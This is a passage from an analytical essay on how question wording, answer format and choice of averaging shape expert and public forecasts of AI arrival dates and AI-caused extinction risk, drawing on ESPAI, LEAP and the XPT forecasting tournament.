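Question order is another possible explanation. Before the FAOL question, participants forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, followed by science and healthcare. Thinking of a job that is especially hard to automate may have made full automation seem less likely. Support theory predicts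 that people will give an event a lower probability when a question brings to mind specific ways it could fail to happen.

Participants may also have understood the milestones differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupations" could make people think of physical work more than "tasks" does. People may also have imagined employers replacing their workers, even though the question told them to consider only whether machines could do the job. An occupation can involve responsibility and trust as well as tasks, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the events. Because ESPAI varies the definition, the preamble and the question order together, it can't measure their separate effects. An experiment could measure them, for example by putting the HLMI question after the questions about occupations.

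### From three answers to one curve

The published dates also depend on how analysts combine thousands of sets of three answers into one curve. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see which analytical choices affected the dates.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's answers. A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. They chose the curve that minimized the squared error,

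L = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the person's stated probability at each point and p̂ᵢ is the probability on the fitted curve. This treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad near 50% and near 99%. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The miss is only about ten percentage points, but it turns a one-in-ten chance of failure into one in several thousand.

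Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

This heavily penalizes a curve for approaching certainty when the respondent did not. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. He estimated informally that the original method fitted more than 15% of the responses very badly, but most of its fits were acceptable, so neither change had much effect on the combined forecast.

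How to combine the individual curves matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few answers of "never" overwhelm the rest. The mean 50% date for FAOL is about 784,000 years away, while the median is 70. Grace and colleagues instead took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski used the median.

The mean and the median differ when opinion is lopsided. If seven people out of ten say 0% and three say 90%, the mean is 27% and the median is 0%. FAOL forecasts for 2040 and 2060 have roughly this shape, with most people near zero and a minority much higher. By 2080 and 2100 there are two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. In later years most people are close to certain, and the remaining doubters pull the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and later rises above it.

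Adamczewski considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For probabilities of 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%. Lowering the 1% forecast to 0.1% reduces that to about 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But the method fails on the ESPAI data because many people's curves are practically at 0% or 100%, which forces the group's figure to the same extreme.

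Adamczewski's other major change was to pool HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight, as two descriptions of the same event. This is how his results compare with the original method:

| Method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

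In his table, the 50% date for FAOL is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled forecast reaches 80% before either separate forecast, even though half of its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers. This happens because taking the median produces a steeper curve.

The range from 2048 to 2103 describes a typical respondent's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of that spread comes from the different question formats, so it overstates how much the researchers disagree.

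Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence in pooling the milestones. He pooled them partly because readers tend to pick one of the two. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL forecast.

Pooling arrival forecasts for HLMI and FAOL makes sense for a headline about automation but causes problems in a calculation of risk. ESPAI asks participants how good or bad the long-run effects would be if HLMI existed. A probability of disaster from that question should be combined with an arrival curve for HLMI alone, because the same person might give a different probability for FAOL.

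### Timelines that assume arrival this century

A forecast can also look earlier because the question excludes later dates. In April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave a year for this, assuming it happens before 2100. AGI meant a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

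The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 80% that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It's easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 50% leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree AGI exists this century. For any year t before 2100,

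P(AGI by t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by t, if before 2100)

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | With no such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, that happens around 2057 or 2058, so the assumption makes the median about seven years earlier. The multiplication is only approximate because these are group medians, but the assumption cannot make any person's median later.

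The shift is larger for sceptics. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 could still name 2050 as the median year, assuming it arrives by then. That person gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and has no unconditional median this century. Someone nearly certain that AGI is coming could give the same conditional date.

The panel's answers about a software benchmark suggest that asking for a date doesn't always produce an earlier forecast. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. When the wave began in April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and their median date for a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours was 2030. Each increase is a little more than a doubling, but the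 experts allowed about eight months for the first and at least three years for the second. The question that asked for a date produced the more cautious forecast, the reverse of the pattern in ESPAI, though the experts may have expected progress to slow, and the two medians can come from different people.

### From arrival dates to the risk of catastrophe

Any effect of the question on an arrival forecast carries over to a risk of catastrophe calculated from it. Suppose again that arrival brings a 10% chance of immediate catastrophe and that AI poses no other risk. An analyst could take the probability of arrival within 20 years from any of three sets of ESPAI answers:

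| Source of the arrival probability | Median probability within 20 years | Risk of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 50% | 5% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 30% | 3% |
| FAOL, fixed years | 2% | 0.2% |

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest, even though there is no disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be. The answer format accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the change from HLMI to FAOL for a factor of 15.

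Much of that factor of 15 comes from using medians. With the mean fixed-years answers, the risk is about 3.5% for HLMI and 1.2% for FAOL, which differ by a factor of less than three. The typical FAOL respondent almost rules out automation within 20 years, but a minority gives it a substantial chance. The mean reflects that minority's answers, so it is better for estimating the group's average risk, while the median is better for describing the typical respondent's view.

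A longer horizon also reduces the differences. After 50 years, the median answers are 90% for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format and 10% for FAOL in the fixed-years format. The corresponding risks are 9% and 1%, a ninefold difference rather than a 25-fold one.

The implied risk also depends on the choice of analysis. The original HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, which implies a 5% risk by then. Adamczewski's pooled curve reaches only 20% in 2048, which implies a 2% risk. Using the 50% from LEAP's conditional timeline for 2050 would also give 5%, but the unconditional figure is closer to 4%.

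These calculations apply the same 10% conditional risk to every milestone and arrival date, but people who think a later arrival is safer should give the later milestone a lower risk.

ESPAI tested the two formats only on milestones, namely individual tasks, occupations, HLMI and FAOL. Its extinction questions all ask for a probability, so they can't show whether asking for a year would change the stated risk of catastrophe. A direct test would need much lower fixed probabilities than 10%, 50% and 90%. Researchers could ask one random group for the years by which the cumulative risk reaches 0.5%, 1% and 5%, with "never" as an explicit option, and another for the risk by several fixed dates.

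## Randomised wordings of the extinction question

ESPAI's three randomly assigned extinction questions vary the event and the horizon, not the answer format. The basic wording asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline. Another adds "within the next 100 years". The last has no deadline but asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" instead. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

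| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Human inability to control AI, no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. To see whether two means differ by more than chance would allow, divide the gap between them by its standard error:

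z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's mean, s is its standard deviation and n is its size. If the wording made no difference, z would fall outside −2 to 2 about one time in twenty.

| Comparison | Gap in means | z | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, minus 100 years | 1.8 points | 1.7 | −0.3 to 3.9 |
| Inability to control AI, minus AI advances | 3.2 points | 2.7 | 0.9 to 5.5 |

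The hundred-year limit lowered the mean, as expected under the horizon rule, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The gap for the control wording is harder to explain by chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

### Why the time limit made so little difference

Respondents who already had this century in mind had no reason to answer differently when the question mentioned a hundred years. Some may believe that nearly all of the danger falls within that period, and others may have assumed that a question with no deadline was about the foreseeable future. People may also have ignored the limit and reported a general impression of AI risk, as the regular forecasters in the Assad experiment seem to have done when they gave almost the same answer for three months and six months.

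ESPAI's timelines give a rough estimate of how much a hundred-year limit should lower the mean. The average HLMI curve reaches 80% in about 2110, so a little over 80% of the arrival probability falls within a hundred years of the survey. If HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, is equally dangerous whenever it comes, and causes any catastrophe at once, the hundred-year mean should be at least 80% of the no-limit mean of 16.2%. That is about 13%, or 3.2 points lower. The confidence interval for the difference includes both 3.2 and zero, so respondents may have taken full account of the limit or not noticed it at all.

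The check gives a different result for full automation of labor (FAOL). The forecast probability of FAOL is only slightly above 50% after a hundred years, so respondents who tied the danger to it should have cut their answers almost in half, to a little over 8%. Answers did not fall that far, so the argument that respondents paid attention to the hundred-year limit depends on their having had something like HLMI in mind.

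It would be hard to settle this by repeating the experiment with more people. A survey would need about 2,500 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points, and ESPAI had only 2,778 respondents in total in 2023. Varying the horizon more widely would be more efficient, because someone who ignores the limit will give the same answer for ten years as for a thousand.

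The 2023 data may already contain part of the answer, because most participants also gave a timeline for HLMI or FAOL. Participants who think HLMI is unlikely within a century should give much lower answers with the time limit than without it, if they noticed the limit. If the limit made no difference to their answers, an analyst could compare them with participants who expect HLMI soon. Lower answers from the late-timeline group under both wordings would suggest that respondents were thinking about this century whether or not the question mentioned it. Similar answers from both groups would suggest that respondents weren't thinking about dates at all. However, the subgroups would be small, and people who expect HLMI late may be less worried for other reasons.

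Asking each person about several horizons would show more than asking about only one. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey in which 395 people estimated the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. Each person's first answer is like an ESPAI answer, since they haven't yet seen another horizon. Their later answers show how they respond once they can compare horizons. If the first answers barely differ between horizons but the later ones differ more, people have views about timing that a single question doesn't bring out.

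### A narrower event with a higher probability

Loss of control is one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, along with misuse by a government or a terrorist group. By the part–whole rule, extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, but the mean for the control wording was 3.2 points higher. Random assignment makes the groups alike except by chance, so the most likely explanation is that some people would give the narrower event a higher probability than the broader one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

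The 2022 survey had the same reversal, with a mean of 20.5% among the 162 people who got the control wording and 15.7% among the 149 who got the basic one. That gap isn't convincing by itself (z is about 1.8), but treating the two waves as separate samples and combining them gives a gap of about 3.5 points (z is about 3.2).

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. The top figure must belong to the control wording, since no other wording had a median as high as 10%. Because that figure is only just over half, the median would have dropped below 10% if about ten of the 661 people given that wording had answered 5% instead of 10%. The wording would then no longer appear to double the median.

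One explanation, from support theory, is that "future AI advances" is vague, while "human inability to control" AI describes a particular failure and may remind people of arguments or films about it.

The phrase is also worded almost as if human inability to control AI were a fact, so some people may have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI. That conditional probability can be much higher than the probability that humans lose control and go extinct as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that people who misread the question this way answer 40% on average. If respondents attribute all of the risk to loss of control, about 13% of them would have to misread the question to raise the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. If they attribute half of the risk to it, about 35% would. A survey could avoid the problem by asking separately how likely humans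 are to lose control and how likely extinction would be if they did.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered an explicitly conditional question. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 respondents, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

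Those numbers are surprisingly low. The condition rules out a future in which advanced AI never arrives, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, so both differences should make the answers higher than those to the basic extinction question. The medians are equal instead, and the conditional mean is 7.2 points lower. Suppose everyone gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing. The averaging rule then requires

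16.2% = 90% × 9% + 10% × P(catastrophe if no HLMI)

For this to hold, AI would need an 81% chance of destroying or disempowering humanity in a world where it never reaches HLMI. Hardly anyone can believe that. Neither sampling error nor averaging explains the gap. The standard error of the 16.2% is only about 0.6 points, and if each person's conditional answer is at least as high as their unconditional one, the same must be true of the means.

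Partition dependence could account for much of the gap, because a respondent who splits probability equally among the options gives extinction 50% in a yes-or-no question but only 20% in a list of five outcomes. If 24% of respondents had no firm view and answered this way, and the other 76% had a mean belief of 5.5% in both formats, the overall mean would be about 16% for the yes-or-no question and 9% for the list.

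| Format | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, yes or no | 24% × 50% + 76% × 5.5% | 16.2% |
| Five outcomes | 24% × 20% + 76% × 5.5% | 9.0% |

This reproduces both means, and the medians can stay at 5% because most people aren't affected. The 24% is only a fitted value, and a smaller share would do if something else contributed. But the other outcomes show signs of an equal-share habit. Grace and colleagues break the answers down by region, workplace and how much people had thought about the subject, and the median for the neutral outcome was exactly 20% in all seven groups they list.

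A list of outcomes also reminds people of futures in which things go well. Because the answers must add up to 100%, anyone who raises the probability of catastrophe has to lower the probability of another outcome.

The questions also describe different events. The extinction questions mention "permanent and severe disempowerment", while the five-outcome question gives only extinction as an example. A respondent who expects machines to run the world and treat people kindly might count that as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome. The condition that HLMI is built also excludes some catastrophes, because if a weaker AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to build HLMI. The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, after respondents had spent time thinking about what AI might do.

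None of this explains well why the gap grew. In 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, only 1.7 points below the mean for the basic extinction question. A year later it had fallen to 9%, while the extinction mean hardly moved. A format effect should have been about as large in both years. Such an effect is still possible because the 2022 sample was small, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points on its extinction mean.

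Grace and colleagues point out that the medians are close, and suggest that extinction or severe disempowerment may account for most of the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes. The means don't support this, because the mean for extinction or severe disempowerment (16.2%) is higher than the mean for all extremely bad outcomes (9%). Each person answered both kinds of question, so the raw data could show how many people gave extinction a higher probability than they gave all extremely bad outcomes together.

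*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used an older version of the five-outcome question. Respondents also assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes. They gave the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", a mean probability of 18%, twice ESPAI's 9%. The survey's definition of HLMI was less demanding, requiring only that it carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human.

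Their higher figure depends heavily on who answered:

| Group | Responses | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

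The conference participants supplied about two-thirds of the 170 responses. Many had chosen to attend meetings about AGI and its risks, and they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted the conferences. The 55 responses from the two more technical groups average about 7%, close to the 9% that technical researchers gave ESPAI in the same format a decade later. Müller and Bostrom didn't also ask for a single probability of extinction, so their survey can't show whether the format lowered the answers.

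### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect than those described so far when it surveyed the public alongside the XPT. The XPT report puts the number of participants at 912, and a post by the institute and Bridget Williams describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

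The institute ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. This time it gave them ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Percentage answer divided by odds answer |
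|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The graduates rated extinction this century as 15,000 times as likely as a lifetime death from lightning on the percentage scale, and 50 times less likely on the odds scale. But their view of AI's share of the risk hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have a fairly stable sense of which risks are larger but no stable estimate of how large they are.

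The follow-up changed both the answer scale and the information people saw, so the survey can't show which mattered more. People may have learned from the examples how small a probability can be, but the examples may also have acted as anchors, drawing answers towards the probabilities of the rare events on the list. The scale could have an effect even without examples, because people often hear odds like "1 in a million" about lotteries and freak accidents, while percentages are more common for elections and the weather.

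Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, odds without examples, and odds with examples. The lightning example would be about 0.0003% as a percentage. A fifth group could get odds with only fairly common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If its answers were close to those from the percentage groups, the rare examples would be the main cause of the difference between formats.

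Research on risk communication gives some reason to distrust both scales. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns that "1 in X" figures with different denominators are hard to compare, and that some readers take a larger X to mean a larger risk. A graduate who made that mistake would have entered a large X to express serious concern.

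Percentages have a practical lower limit because many people answer in whole numbers. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier survey of Americans, the most common probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Some of the 1% answers may mean "almost impossible". The median is more than seven times the graduates' 2% for the same event and deadline, so public answers vary widely even when the question doesn't mention odds.

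Answer ranges can hide differences between small probabilities. The Harvard event survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offered seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5%". Respondents who put the risk at 4% and at 1 in 30 million would have ticked the same box.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the XPT report's lead author, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

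### Whether ESPAI's 5% could mean something much smaller

If AI researchers respond to the answer scale as the graduates did, ESPAI's 5% is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Grace and colleagues accept that their participants might show a similar effect to some degree, although expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. In its FAQ, AI Impacts argues that a large effect is unlikely. A person who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny probability.

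This is a good argument against rounding, but the graduates' answers show its limits. Their median for extinction from all causes was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. They probably didn't round up from a tiny probability. Someone who thinks only that extinction is "very unlikely" may have no number in mind until they see the question's scale, and 5% is a natural way to express that view on a scale from 0 to 100.

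AI Impacts has a stronger reply, which is that people who had thought more about advanced AI gave higher probabilities in 2023. The median extinction risk was 9% among those who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% among those who had given it little or very little. If a little reflection on rare events were enough to bring the numbers down, the first group should have given lower estimates than the second. This doesn't show that thought raises the estimate, because worry can also lead people to think about AI in the first place. It does make it less likely that the higher numbers come only from people who had never considered the question.

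AI Impacts also notes that, as far as it knows, only one survey has found such an extreme drop, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Both points are fair. Asking a random part of the next ESPAI sample the odds question would show whether AI researchers' answers change as much as the graduates' did, but not which scale gives the better estimate.

### The objection that the questions presuppose a threat

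Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that this framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. He objected especially to questions that tell people to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He said almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

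Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and left unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist.

AI Impacts replies that it tests its questions by having people talk through their thoughts as they take the survey. It also asks about the same topic in several ways to see whether the wording matters, and when it does, it keeps all the versions and reports the difference. The 2023 survey used four wordings to ask about extinction and similar outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

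The results for the four wordings address some of the criticism. If assuming HLMI inflated the estimates, the wording with that assumption should have had the highest mean, but it had the lowest. Van Erven's complaints are reasonable, but more detail might not have lowered the estimates, because the wording about human inability to control AI comes closest to naming a mechanism and had the highest mean. Specifying a time frame of a hundred years made little difference.

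Comparing these wordings can't test Dietterich's broader point, because all four mention human extinction. If mentioning it makes people take it more seriously, it could raise all four results. Katja Grace told Scientific American that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that it's hard to find out without mentioning the risk. A survey could ask a random group to list the most important long-run effects of AI before any question brings up extinction, and count how many mention it.

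ESPAI's design also allows a partial test of whether the topics that come earlier in a survey affect the stated risk of extinction. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction, so their answers about extinction can be compared with those of the other half.

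## The same forecasters asked about several horizons

Unlike ESPAI, the XPT asked each forecaster for the probability of a disaster by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The answers roughly show when the forecasters expected the danger to come.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. Clancy (2023) describes its four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Finally, the merged groups saw each other's forecasts and discussions. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage after the first, and they typically spent dozens of hours on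 the tournament.

The XPT bases its prizes for questions about 2030 on what happens. Outcomes for dates as late as 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, so for later dates it used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method works on questions that resolve, but it can't show that the method works for questions about 2100.

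The incentives therefore change between the 2030 and 2050 questions. The accuracy prizes also give forecasters little reason to estimate tiny probabilities precisely. If a forecaster believes that extinction by 2030 has a 0.02% chance but answers zero, an ordinary accuracy score will barely change if humanity survives, and no prizes will be awarded if it doesn't.

### The medians at three dates

Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the final medians for AI. Extinction here means a population below 5,000.

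| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Both groups gave a much higher probability of extinction for 2100 than for 2030. The superforecasters' figure was 3,800 times as high, and the experts' was 150 times as high. But unlike the regular forecasters in the Assad experiment, both groups answered for every date, which encourages people to make their answers differ.

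The experts' extinction estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

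### From cumulative probabilities to yearly hazards

The forecasters stopped updating at the end of October 2022, so the three dates mark off periods of roughly 8, 20 and 50 years. Take the experts' extinction figures for 2030 and 2050. Their medians imply a 99.98% chance of avoiding extinction by AI until the end of 2030 and a 98.9% chance of avoiding it until the end of 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives a 98.92% chance of getting through 2031–2050 for a world that has reached 2031. The twentieth root of that is 99.946% a year, so the average hazard is about 0.054% a year. In general,

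h = 1 − ((1 − C₂) / (1 − C₁))^(1/n)

where C₁ and C₂ are the cumulative probabilities at the start and end of a period of n years. When the numbers are this small, dividing the added probability by the number of years gives nearly the same answer.

| Average yearly hazard | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
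| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

In the superforecasters' forecasts, the extinction hazard keeps rising, and 92% of this century's risk comes after 2050. This would make sense if they believe that AI able to kill everyone is decades away. In the experts' forecasts, the hazard peaks between 2031 and 2050 and then declines a little, as it would if they thought the most dangerous time is when advanced AI arrives.

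A forecaster's hazard can fall over time even if she doesn't expect the world to become safer. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a 5% yearly risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Her hazard in the first year is 0.5%. If humanity is still alive after twenty years, she has evidence that AI is harmless, so her hazard drops to about 0.19% even though nothing about AI has changed.

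The superforecasters' extinction hazard rises, but their catastrophe hazard falls slightly after 2050. On their medians, extinction makes up 1% of the catastrophe risk by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. In the arguments Hadshar collected from the teams, some forecasters thought that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by reaching them. This may explain why extinction's share grows, since those obstacles might matter less with the technology of 2090 than with that of 2030, and an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without overcoming them.

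These hazards are only indicative, because the three medians can come from different people. For example, one forecaster might put the risk at 0% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, a second at 2% by both dates, and a third at 5% by both dates. The medians are 2% and 5%, and subtracting them gives three percentage points of risk after 2050. But two of the forecasters see no risk in that period, and the other sees six points.

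The experts' decline after 2050 is also fragile. If their median for 2050 had been about 0.9% instead of 1.1%, the hazard would have been level from 2031 to 2100. With 29 experts, the median is one person's answer, so small changes near the middle of the group could remove the peak. The superforecasters' rise is much more robust. Their hazard would have been level after 2030 only if their median for 2050 had been about 0.11%, nearly four times what it was.

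Clancy had the same problem when he converted the XPT's forecasts of engineered pandemics into yearly risks. The experts' implied yearly risk rose from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35%, then fell to 0.05% after 2050. He treated the pattern as weak evidence because most of the changes were small compared with the noise and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. He also built a pessimistic curve from answers near the experts' 90th percentile at each date. Its yearly risk started at roughly 0.75%, fell to 0.34% and rose again to 0.64%. Perhaps no expert believed in that dip, since a different person can be near the 90th percentile at each date.

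### Spread, zeros and the choice of average

Forecasters within each group also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Leaving out answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

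It makes sense that relative disagreement is widest at the shortest horizon. To estimate the probability of extinction by 2030, a forecaster has to multiply the chances that dangerous AI arrives in time, that it turns against people, and that it succeeds quickly. If one forecaster's estimate is ten times another's at each step, their final estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Many forecasters agree that dangerous AI is likely to arrive by 2100, so that source of disagreement shrinks at the longer horizon.

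Seven of the 163 answers about human extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. A zero could mean that the forecaster thinks this is impossible, or that they rounded down a very small probability. Taken literally, a zero for 2100 also requires a zero for 2030 and 2050, and no later evidence could raise the probability.

Zeros have little effect on a mean or a median, but a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and the near-zero curves in the ESPAI data pulled it down in a similar way. Analysts therefore drop the zeros before calculating a geometric mean, which excludes the most sceptical participants. With zeros left out, the participants' answers for 2100 correspond to an average hazard of 0.013% a year by the median, 0.12% by the mean and 0.0055% by the geometric mean. The choice of average alone can therefore change the result by a factor of about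 22.

The choice matters even more at short horizons. Here are five invented forecasters:

| Horizon | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0%, 0.000001%, 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| 2100 | 0%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 2%, 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The mean is about six times the median for 2100, but about 2,000 times the median for 2030. The yearly hazard after 2030 is more than 450 times the earlier hazard when calculated from the medians, but only about 30% higher when calculated from the means, because one worried forecaster accounts for nearly all of the group's average risk by 2030. The steep rise in the superforecasters' hazard therefore describes a typical superforecaster, and the group's average risk could rise much more gently.

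Instead of treating everyone equally, a reader could give more weight to the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group:

| AI extinction, top fifth by reciprocal score | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| 5 AI experts | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Their figures are mostly far lower, but the hazards change in the same directions. The superforecasters' hazard rises after 2050, from about 0.0001% to 0.0017% a year, and the experts' falls slightly, from 0.004% to 0.003%. Five experts are too few to support strong conclusions. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have talked about forecasting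 for years, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's views.

### A thousand years and a wider set of harms

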